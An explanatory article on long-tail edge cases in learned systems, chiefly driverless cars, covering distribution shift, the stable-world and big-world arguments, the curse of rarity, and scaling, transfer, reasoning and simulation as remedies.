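# Long-tail edge cases in open-world deployment of learned systems

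## What edge cases are and why they matter in open environments

In machine learning, an edge case is a situation that is missing from or under-represented in a system's training data. Driverless cars encounter edge cases on the road, and diagnostic imaging models encounter them in the clinic. The system usually produces an output anyway, so the car still steers and the model still returns a diagnosis. Learned systems tend to perform well where they have plenty of data and erratically where they have little, and public roads and hospitals keep producing situations that nobody listed in advance.

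### Fitting a model to a finite record

A learned system starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect examples that each pair an input x (a camera image, a chest X-ray) with a correct answer y (where the pedestrian is, which disease the patient has). A training procedure repeatedly runs the function on the examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples that they usually take from the same collection but don't use in training.

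Training minimizes average error, so a type of situation that makes up one in several thousand examples has almost no effect on the resulting model. Testing on data from the same collection does little to expose the problem. If the collection has no flooded roads, the test set has none either, and the score does not measure how the system handles them.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for difficult scenes such as construction zones, furniture on the road and vehicles cutting in. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then discarded about seven in ten of the filtered scenes, which left 0.03 per cent.

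Suppose 300 miles in every million are difficult in this way. One car drives every ordinary mile correctly but mishandles all 300 difficult ones. Another handles the difficult miles but brakes too sharply on 300 ordinary ones. Both score 99.97 per cent, but only the first is dangerous. Across a large fleet, 0.03 per cent is also a lot of miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, and 0.03 per cent of that would be about 60,000 miles.

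The *long tail* usually means the many situations that are each rare but together too frequent or too harmful to ignore. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) illustrates it with a lottery. Someone who recorded the outcomes of a million Powerball tickets to learn what tickets pay might well see one $50,000 prize. They would almost certainly not see the grand prize, the one buyers dream of, because its odds are 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket. Severe crashes are also very rare per mile, and they are the outcomes that matter most.

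There is no complete list of the types of event a vehicle can meet on the road. Koopman expects these events to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the rare types together hold a large share of the probability. If so, the total probability of all the types not yet seen, called the missing mass, could remain substantial after a great deal of driving.

### Closed worlds, open worlds and shifts between them

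Standard training and testing assume that training data, test data and the data met in use all come from one probability distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe it as assuming that the environment does not change and that the model stays fixed once in use. Chess meets the first of these conditions because its rules do not change. An *open world* is an environment that may change and whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. Medicine is often an open world, and diagnosis often has to proceed on incomplete and uncertain information. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* finds that the medical uses of AI it examines nevertheless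 rely on the closed-world assumption.

Makers of driverless cars try to limit the conditions their vehicles face by defining an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle is designed to operate. This helps only in part, because a model can still fail on inputs inside the domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, so Chinese signs fall outside its domain. Rare European signs fall inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn them. The model can also fail to learn a sign because the developers tuned its training for the highest overall score.

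When the statistics of the data met in use differ from those of the training data, there has been a *distribution shift*. Write p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) separates three forms:

- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). A vision model learns from daytime images and then works at night. Pedestrians are still pedestrians, but the pictures look different.
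- Changed frequencies, or prior probability shift: q(y) differs from p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Each disease looks on a scan as it always did, but more or fewer patients have it.
- Changed meaning, or concept shift: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same input now calls for a different answer.

The effect of changed frequencies is easy to underestimate. Suppose a certain shadow on a scan is ten times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where one patient in three is sick, the shadow raises the odds of illness from 1 to 2 to 10 to 2, a probability of 83 per cent. In a screening programme where one person in 200 is sick, the same shadow raises the odds from 1 to 199 to 10 to 199, a probability of under 5 per cent. A model trained on the clinic's scans that still outputs 83 per cent at the screening centre is badly wrong, even though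 the image resembles those in its training data.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, is a well-known example of changed meaning outside driving and medicine. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* recounts how it missed the 2009 swine flu, which began in March and peaked in October, because it had learned from earlier years that infections run high in winter and low in summer. Real shifts seldom match one formula exactly, and in an epidemic people's searches presumably change along with the disease.

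An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Koopman illustrates this with two clusters of data points, one collected on dry roads and one on wet roads. Point A lies between the clusters and is perhaps a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. A system without examples of damp roads may arbitrarily treat A as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, for which the data offer no basis for a response. An edge case need not be OOD, however. Koopman notes that a lone point can also belong to the distribution the developers meant to sample but be missing from the data by chance, as with a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand.

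*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case, a near-synonym of edge case, in terms of probability. A new observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if its probability under the training data is close to zero. Under this definition, fog is no longer a corner case once a model has trained on it. Taken literally, the definition would make every new photograph a corner case, because no two photographs are identical and a new one has a probability of zero in a finite collection. The definition therefore needs a measure of nearness, and one of the detectors the paper proposes uses the distance from a new image to its closest neighbours in the training set.

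Designers can foresee some edge cases. A company that has never driven in snow, for example, knows that it lacks data on snow. *Unknown unknowns* are cases that the designers did not foresee and that the system gets wrong with high confidence. Koopman's team found one in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

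A *foundation model* is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Pretraining typically uses unlabelled data, and the model learns, for instance, by predicting a hidden part of a text or video from the rest. Waymo's driving simulator, for example, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then adapted it to produce the camera and lidar (laser-ranging) signals of its own cars. The simulator can generate scenes that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Foundation models complicate the definition of an edge case, because "the training data" now includes both the fleet's logs and whatever was in the pretraining data.

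### Four kinds of edge case

Edge cases differ in how they come to be missing from the data, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

| Kind | Why the data lack it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but part of the training distribution | The sample was too small | Oil on a dry road |
| New combination of familiar parts | The parts are present, the arrangement is not | A stop sign in a worker's hand |
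| Shifted setting | The developers collected data under other conditions | A damp road, night, another country |
| Something new in kind | Nothing like it was in the data | An elephant on a city street |

More driving in the same conditions will eventually include oil spills. For a shifted setting, developers have to collect data elsewhere or imitate the new conditions. Entirely new kinds of situation are harder to plan for, although some are ordinary where they occur. Koopman, for example, has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers give way to crossing jet fighters.

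New combinations are the least obvious of the four, and Koopman's best examples are of this kind. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A high-visibility vest or a visible construction zone would be a clue, but the zone may be round the corner. Koopman also asks how a car should interpret a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

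*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that a world with many dimensions has exponentially many corner cases, and that fixing one does not fix the others. Thirty features that are each either present or absent allow 2^30 combinations, over a billion, even though a modest data set could show each individual feature many times. This count exaggerates the difficulty because most combinations do not change what a driver should do, but nothing shows in advance which ones do.

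How a case is classified depends partly on the model. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a known object in an unusual place behaves like an unknown object for a model that relies on location, but is not a corner case for a model that ignores it. The kinds can also occur together, as when fog hides unfamiliar debris. A person can cause any of them deliberately, and an *adversarial input* is one someone chooses in order to make the system fail.

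### Rare in the world or rare in the data

People in the industry, however, mostly use "edge case" to mean an event that is rare in the world. Tech Brew reports that the favourite example of Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, is a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Xu and colleagues likewise measured the rarity of the scenes themselves, by having a language model score scenes in several driving data sets from 0 to 100. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) also starts from rare and unexpected scenarios, but it describes rarity as subjective and defines it relative to a reference set of known scenes, which is close to Koopman's view.

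Koopman (2026), in the slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, defines an edge case as "Something insufficiently addressed in training", regardless of whether people find the situation unusual or whether it is objectively common. Road works, for example, are familiar to commuters, but *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) treats them as part of the long tail because the instrumented fleets that gather driving data under-represent them.

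School buses show why the choice of definition matters. According to Tech Brew, the industry does not count the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses as an edge case, because such encounters are relatively common. A developer who lists edge cases by rarity will therefore leave school buses off the list. Under Koopman's definition, the developer has to check the data instead, and check it for more than buses. A car must stay stopped while the stop sign on the side of a bus is extended, but can ignore the sign when it is folded back. It must also stop when a crossing guard holds out a paddle, but not when the paddle hangs loosely at the guard's side. A dataset with thousands of images of buses could still have few examples of one of these arrangements. Waymo recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, and the US regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked,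 according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The definition by training data is better for judging a system, because someone with access to the data can check it. But Koopman applies it too broadly when he holds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case, a claim he expects people to dispute. If every error counts as an edge case, calling an error one no longer helps explain it. For example, Hodge and colleagues' detector failed to learn a sign because of its training settings, not its training data.

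### The question and three answers to it

*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for. This is weak evidence about whether the cars are improving, since a larger fleet would encounter more unusual situations even if each car were getting better. It is still unclear whether larger models and broader pretraining reduce the number of unhandled cases, or whether open environments produce new ones as fast as the models learn.

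One position is that open worlds will keep producing cases that no record contains. It draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plentiful data. His *Psychological AI* accordingly distinguishes forecasting an uncertain future from predicting within a population already sampled. A second position is that models pretrained on broad enough data will have learned something relevant to most situations a car or a clinic can present. Waymo's simulator relies on this assumption. The third position is that designers can manage rare cases without training the model on them, provided that the system recognises unfamiliar inputs (*OOD detection*), declines to answer when its confidence is low (*selective prediction*), and falls back on a safe default or on *remote assistance*, in which human staff advise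 or direct the vehicle from a distance. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) applies this position to traffic.

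## The view that open worlds keep producing new cases

Gerd Gigerenzer, director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studies how people make decisions with little time and information. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he argues that complex algorithms will keep failing in unstable situations, however much data and computing power they get. Some computer scientists and engineers have reached related conclusions in other ways.

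### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's examples of stable situations, where nothing changes unexpectedly, are chess, Go and routine industrial tasks. His examples of unstable ones include epidemics and most forecasts of human behaviour. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about the book, he advises against using algorithms to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime within a year, and recommends training experts instead.

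The principle rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under *risk*, a decision-maker knows every possible future state, its consequences and its probability, as in a lottery. Under *uncertainty*, nobody can know them all. In his slides for *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer recommends finely tuned optimization under risk and robust rules of thumb, or heuristics, under uncertainty.

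Gigerenzer's main evidence is the record of Google Flu Trends after it missed the swine flu. Google's engineers raised the number of search terms in the model from 45 to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google closed the service in 2015. Gigerenzer and three colleagues tested a much simpler rule on the same eight years of data, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal last week's. The true share averaged 1.8 per cent. Behavioral Scientist reports that Google's predictions were off by 0.38 percentage points on average and the simple rule's by 0.20.

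Statistics offers an explanation of how a method that ignores most of the data can win:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another, and noise is whatever no method could predict. A model with many adjustable numbers can have little bias but a lot of variance, because it also fits random variation in its sample. A rule with no adjustable numbers does not have this variance, although it may be biased.

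Gigerenzer uses investment as an example in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing the best mix of assets. To use it for 50 assets, an investor has to estimate 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances from past data. For his own retirement, Markowitz split his money equally among the assets, which requires no estimates.

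More data reduces the variance of a complex model, so such models do well when data are plentiful and the world stays the same. If the world changes, more data from the past only makes the model's estimate of the old conditions more precise.

### From an open world to continuing failures

Applied to learned systems, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the situations that an open environment may present.
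2. The environment changes, so even a complete list would go out of date.
3. A complex model fitted to past data inherits the gaps in those data.
4. Therefore the model will keep failing in new ways, however much data its developers add.

Gigerenzer applies his argument to newer and larger models too. He regards a deep neural network as a sophisticated form of regression, and argues that more computing power does not change this, just as a car with a million horsepower is faster but still a car.

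People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that there are too many cases, that the cases change, and that other agents react to the system. Each claim describes a different problem for developers.

**Too many cases.** Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, largely because good driving depends on local context. His examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, Halloween, and students who run across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before class. But a huge number of cases does not by itself defeat a learned system. The transport engineers Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the state space of Go as 10^360, far more than any training set could contain, and Go programs still play better than any human. These programs can generate unlimited practice games because the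 rules determine exactly what follows each move. Streets have no such complete set of rules. (Even in Go, opponents have found positions that superhuman programs misplay.)

Open worlds keep producing cases that past data does not cover. Swine flu had different symptoms from earlier strains and infected more young people, so records of past flu seasons were a poor guide to it. On the road, new kinds of vehicle appear and cities rebuild junctions. Developers therefore have to keep collecting data, but the number of unhandled cases does not have to stay large. Suppose a fleet starts with 1,000 kinds of situation that it cannot handle, 100 new kinds appear every year, and by the end of each year engineers have fixed half of everything outstanding. The backlog falls towards 100 and stays there. If the engineers fix nine in ten, it settles at about 11. New failures continue forever in both versions,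 which is consistent with the argument, but the second fleet is much safer. The argument is incomplete without a premise about how quickly new cases appear compared with how quickly developers deal with them.

**Other agents react.** Many people searched for flu symptoms in 2009 because they were curious about the epidemic, and Google's model could not distinguish them from people who were ill. Drivers and pedestrians can also react to the learned system. For example, if pedestrians discover that a robotaxi always brakes for them, they may step in front of it more often. Data collected before the launch would not show this, because the launch causes it, and people may change their behaviour again after each update.

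Premise 3 is also less secure than it looks, because a model may respond correctly to a situation missing from its data if the situation resembles others in the right way. Gigerenzer doubts that deep networks can do this as people do. He points out that children recognise school buses after seeing one or a few, while deep networks need thousands of pictures and can still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. His example concerns image classifiers trained for one task, so it doesn't settle what models with much broader pretraining can do.

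### Gigerenzer's prediction for cars

In the interview with Fractal, Gigerenzer predicts that Level 5 cars, which would drive safely in the full range of conditions with no human backup, will not arrive. His reasons are that human drivers are unpredictable and AI deals badly with uncertainty. He instead expects the spread of Level 4 cars, which drive without human intervention but only in restricted areas.

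He argues that to benefit from Level 4, societies will need stable environments and more predictable people, and may eventually stop humans from driving. In Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he extends this to AI in general, saying that to get the most out of it, "we have to make the world more predictable." The show notes for his El Podcast interview list the redesign of cities for robotaxis as a topic, and attribute the slow progress towards general self-driving to the world's instability as well as to limits on computing.

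The main part of the prediction has held up well so far. Robotaxis operate within defined areas, and nobody sells a car that drives everywhere unaided. The condition has held up less well, because Waymo's cars work among ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in cities that did not first clear their streets of human drivers. But Waymo limits where its cars go and employs remote staff to help them, so its service is not a clean test of what the software can do alone.

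One possible reason for this success is that stability depends on how far ahead a system has to predict. A car mostly needs to predict where a pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, and the pedestrian's position and speed are a good guide. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within a year is much harder, though both tasks involve human behaviour. Stability therefore has to be measured independently of how well the algorithm performs. Otherwise a defender of the principle could call any street stable once robotaxis work there, and no result could count against the principle.

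### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on systems that learn by trial and error, have a different reason to expect continuing failures. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises their *big world hypothesis* that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent (the system acting in it). The agent therefore cannot represent the optimal policy, which gives the best action in every situation, or the optimal value function, which gives the long-run reward to expect from each situation.

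This argument concerns the model's limited capacity, whereas Gigerenzer's concerns what past data can reveal about the future. Even with a complete record of all driving, a model too small to absorb it would have to discard some knowledge, and some of what it discarded would eventually matter.

According to the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially and makes larger models possible. One reason is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. A car with sharper cameras, for example, has more to model.

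*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more general reason. An agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) develops a formal setting based on a similar idea, in which being part of the environment limits an agent, whatever its capacity.

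Researchers who accept the hypothesis tend to favour continual learning, in which an agent keeps adapting for as long as it is in use. Gigerenzer prefers simple rules instead, although his flu rule also adapts, since it takes in a new figure every week. If a car company used continual learning, a driving model approved in January might behave differently in June, so the company would have to keep testing it.

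The hypothesis is plausible as a claim about perfect behaviour, but a car does not need to behave perfectly. It can ignore most of what is in a street, such as the arrangement of leaves on a tree. The human brain is also vastly smaller than the world, yet people can drive. The hypothesis leaves open whether the part of the world that affects driving fits into a model, which is the question that matters here. The thesis contrasts this hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds roughly that models trained on more and more data converge on a shared representation of reality. If that is correct, an agent trained in a sufficiently rich simulation should be able to act in the real world without further training.

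### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) point out that safety-critical events, such as crashes and near misses, are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They argue that deep learning therefore has trouble learning from these events even when they are in the data. This problem would exist even if the world never changed.

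The difficulty comes from how training adjusts the model's parameters. Each adjustment averages the changes that a batch of examples calls for, and this average is an estimate of the best overall direction, called the gradient. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal events and critical events, and assume that the changes from normal events cancel out on average. Critical events then provide all the useful information, but in any one batch the normal events still add random scatter. Let ρ be the share of events that are critical. If the changes are also about as large for normal events as for critical ones, then

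variance of the estimate from all events ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the estimate from critical events alone

If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, so a developer who used all the events would need about a million times as many to get an equally reliable estimate. Liu and Feng define rarity as the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of a critical event, so when they write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, they mean that halving this probability doubles the factor.

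The result depends on its assumptions, and Liu and Feng note that the one about the size of the changes is most realistic early in training, when the model's parameters are still close to random. A model that already handles ordinary roads well should need only small changes from ordinary examples, so those examples should hide less of the signal later in training.

The problem can get worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, a fleet as safe as human drivers would drive about 100 million miles, on average, for each fatal crash. Standard methods for imbalanced data can usually handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

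Koopman is concerned with a heavy tail of many different rare events, but Liu and Feng hold that the shape of the distribution is not essential to their problem, the curse of rarity. It could arise on a closed test track with only one type of accident, if that accident happened once in a million laps. The curse of rarity therefore explains why known dangers are hard to learn, but adds little to the claim that unknown ones will keep appearing.

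A more direct remedy is to train mainly on critical events. Liu's group did this for testing, using traffic data containing rare safety-critical events to train virtual vehicles that challenge a driverless car. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that these vehicles could make testing thousands of times faster.

Developers still have to decide which events are critical. Liu and Feng explain that crashes alone are not enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses. Much of the recording before a crash, though, may contain nothing dangerous. An unforeseen type of event will enter the training set only if some general warning sign, such as hard braking, happens to flag it.

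Liu and Feng do not conclude that the failures are permanent. They propose making better use of rare data and developing models that reason and generalize better, including foundation models. They point out that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. They also suggest roadside sensors that would make dangerous situations less common. This resembles Gigerenzer's advice to make the environment more predictable, but doesn't require removing human drivers.

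### Simple rules and human drivers

The main weakness in applying the stable-world principle to edge cases is that it compares complex methods with simple ones. Complex models may lose their advantage in an unstable world, but there may still be no simple rule good enough to replace them. A flu forecast can be one number a week, and last week's number is a sensible guess. A driverless car has to identify pedestrians, vehicles and signs in camera images before it can choose what to do, and nobody has a simple rule for identifying them.

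Gigerenzer's own example of catching a ball shows the difficulty. According to his slides for *Psychological AI*, a player can fix their gaze on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The player doesn't have to calculate the ball's path, but they still rely on a very complex visual system to see the ball. A car could likewise use simple rules to choose its speed and following distance, but it would still need a complex model to detect what is in front of it.

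Simple rules can also fail in new situations. Gigerenzer's slides mention the "turkey illusion", named after the story of a turkey that grows more confident each day that the farmer will feed it, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The turkey predicts that today will be like yesterday, which is the same rule that beat Google Flu Trends. The rule worked for flu because infections usually change gradually and a new official figure corrected it every week. A car that misjudges an unfamiliar situation may crash before any correction arrives.

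The two methods in the flu comparison also differed in more than complexity. The simple rule used last week's official figure, while Google's model predicted from search terms. A fairer test of simplicity would give last week's figure to a complex model as well.

Gigerenzer could reply with the advice he gives Fractal, that in uncertain situations people should avoid current AI applications and solve the problems themselves. The learned system is then being compared with human drivers, who also meet situations they have never seen before.

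Koopman accepts this, although he believes edge cases will never run out. He argues that people cope partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate beyond their experience, and partly because they notice when something feels wrong and slow down to gain time. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He could have driven between them, but the scene felt odd, so he slowed down. He then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven on, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner.

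Koopman only had to notice that something was wrong early enough to brake. He did not need to have met this situation before, or even to understand it at first. Premise 4 is therefore less alarming for any driver who can do the same, but Koopman thinks machine learning lacks the common sense required. In his view, developers need to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and he expects that to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all.

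## The view that scale and broad pretraining shrink the tail

Many companies building driverless cars expect the number of unhandled cases to fall as their models and data grow. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, call this the scaling hypothesis in *Driving The Long Tail*. They consider it incomplete but describe it as the implicit playbook of much of their field.

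Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides evidence for this view. Waymo used about 500,000 hours of driving to train models that predict how other road users will move and plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of computing power, as it does for language models, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same proportion.

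That result concerns average performance. Developers give four reasons why performance on rare cases should improve too. A mattress falling from a truck on a highway can illustrate all four.

### Coverage

If a car meets a falling mattress once every ten million miles, a fleet that has driven ten million miles has a 37 per cent chance of never having met one, while a fleet that has driven ten billion should have met about a thousand. Tesla relies heavily on this effect. Carscoops reports that Tesla customers drive roughly 29 million miles a day with the company's Full Self-Driving software engaged, which would mean about three falling mattresses a day at the assumed rate.

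No company can store all the video its cars record, so the cars have to select which clips to save. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes several ways to do this. A car can apply fixed triggers, run small neural networks that look for particular scenes, or compare what the driving model predicted with what then happened. The comparison is the most useful for unforeseen cases because nobody has to specify them beforehand. If the model predicts that a human driver will continue straight and the driver swerves, the car can save the clip.

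Coverage should help most with cases that are rare but in the training distribution. It can also help with shifted settings if the fleet drives in them. This approach assumes that the fleet encounters the event, that something flags the recording of it, and that the model can learn from a few such clips.

Learning from so few clips may be the hardest part. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), also by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, analyses a small neural network that learns from one common type of example and many rare ones. If a rare type makes up a share p of the examples, the useful adjustments for it add up to about pT after T training steps. Random scatter from the common examples grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The useful adjustments stand out from the scatter only when T is at least about

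1 / (d × p²)

A type of case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. Liu and Feng's similar result was most realistic early in training, but here the scatter continues even after the network has learned the common cases, because ordinary driving often allows several correct actions and each recording shows only one.

The same formula shows why filtering helps so much. If engineers raise the share of mattress clips in the training data a hundredfold, the number of steps falls by a factor of ten thousand. The analysis also allows the correct answers for rare cases to be random and independent, so learning one doesn't help with the next. Real rare cases have more in common, which could make them easier to learn, since a mattress, a ladder and a sofa in the road all call for much the same response.

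### Transfer

A fleet may never have recorded a falling mattress, but the web has plenty of text and pictures about mattresses. Transfer would work as follows:

1. A developer pretrains a model on web data, which include photographs of mattresses tied to car roofs and descriptions of them as light, bulky and easily caught by the wind.
2. The developer trains the model further on driving recordings, so that it outputs a path for the car.
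3. On the highway, the camera image of the mattress produces internal features like those the web pictures produced, and what the model learned about loose loads influences the path.

The chip maker NVIDIA took this approach with a driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that models which imitate human drivers remain brittle in rare, dangerous scenes because they have few examples to imitate. NVIDIA's model starts from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The company had already trained that starting model on 3.7 million visual questions and answers to give it some physical common sense.

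*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A large vision-language model describes the hazards in a scene and recommends a response, and a smaller model combines this description with the camera images to plan a path. In the experiments, the large model generated its descriptions in advance, so the results don't show whether it could generate them fast enough on a real road.

Transfer should help most with kinds of things that are new to the fleet but familiar to people elsewhere, such as elephants, and it should also help with shifted settings. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped its software there, and called the result "pure generalization". He supported this with videos of successful drives, which do not give a failure rate. *World Models & End-to-End Approaches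 in Autonomous Driving*, a set of third-party notes, reports that one model from the British company Wayve drove in 500 cities on three continents without further training. It also reports that Wayve needed 500 hours of American data to approach its British performance in the United States, which suggests that a new country can still require some local data.

Transfer works only if the web contains the relevant facts and the model can turn them into steering and braking. Knowing that a mattress is soft is not enough to decide whether to drive over it at 65 miles an hour. Tang and colleagues cite research on road works in which strong foundation models did poorly until developers adapted them to the task.

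### Reasoning at the time of use

A model could also work out what to do when it meets the mattress. Alpamayo-R1 treats each decision as a sequence made up of the camera images, the car's recent motion, a written explanation and a path for the next six seconds. The explanation comes before the path, so it can affect where the car goes. For the mattress, the explanation might be that the straps are loose and the wind is lifting it, so it could land in the lane and the car should drop back now.

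To train the model, NVIDIA's researchers collected explanations that link something visible to a specific driving decision. They criticise earlier data sets for vague advice to be cautious, and for explanations that refer to events later in the clip, which the driver could not yet have seen. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score, to reward sound explanations and paths that agree with them. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation than a version that predicts only the path.

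NVIDIA (2026) presents its Alpamayo models as a way to handle situations that "fall outside a model's training experience". Storyboard18's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo to bring human-like reasoning to autonomous vehicles* gives the example of a major intersection where the traffic lights have failed, which a car would handle without having encountered that exact scene. Reasoning should help most in cases like this, where familiar parts appear in a new combination. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street, from which a model could infer that a child may follow.

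This assumes that the model identifies the parts correctly, that its path follows from its explanation, and that it has enough time. In road tests Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per decision, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 9 feet. If a longer explanation took two seconds, the car would travel 190 feet. Yu and colleagues regard the conflict between slow deliberation and fast control as unresolved. Elluswamy argued in his 2025 talk that the model can reserve long reasoning for situations that require it, but it then has to recognise those situations early, as Koopman did when he slowed down for the dog.

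The models that reason best may be too large to run in a car. NVIDIA describes its first public Alpamayo model, which has 10 billion parameters, as a teacher that developers can use to train smaller models for their vehicles. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a 32-billion-parameter successor with the same role. A smaller model could reproduce its teacher's answers on its training scenes and still lack the teacher's ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

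### Synthesis

Tesla trains a generative world model on the same recordings as its driving model. According to Elluswamy, the driving model outputs an action for a given scene, and the world model uses the scene and the action to generate the next scene, in the form of the sensor data the car would receive. Engineers can run the two in a loop to test how the driving model responds to the results of its own actions.

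Developers could take a recording of a truck with a mattress on top, have a world model simulate the mattress falling off, and repeat the scene at night, in rain and with cars in the next lane. Simulators that reconstruct recorded drives are less suited to this because, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) points out, they depend on what the original sensors captured. Waymo has already simulated a similar scene, a drive behind a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top.

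Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, measured how much synthetic scenes can help with one rare type of vehicle, trucks carrying trees. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0 per cent of these trucks. Adding 500 synthetic clips, 1 per cent more training data, raised this to 69.7 per cent and barely changed accuracy on ordinary scenes. However, the researchers had chosen the type of truck in advance and had a few real clips to work from. Finding a truck is also easier than deciding how to drive behind it.

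Mobileye is trying to automate the choice of scenes with a tool called Meteor. The tool examines a model's failures and proposes an explanation, such as that the model overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, using queries such as "Feet hidden by car hood", and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, Meteor supplies these scenes and generated variations of them as training data. Instead of the average error over all examples, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want training to minimize

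the largest value, over all scenarios s, of the average error on variations of s

Under this rule, a scenario's rarity no longer reduces its importance. A scene with a motorcyclist lying in the road barely affects the overall average, but it can determine the result under this rule if the model performs worst on it.

Synthesis could help with any of the four kinds of edge case, provided somebody requests the right scene and the simulator models it accurately. If simulated mattresses fall like concrete blocks, the car may learn the wrong response.

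### A strong and a weak version of the claim

The strong version of this view is that situations novel to a narrow model are familiar to a broad one. A mattress on the highway, for example, may no longer be an edge case for a model trained on much of the web. NVIDIA goes further and claims that models can handle situations outside their training data. Experiments are needed to show whether pretrained models can do this or whether their training data just cover more situations.

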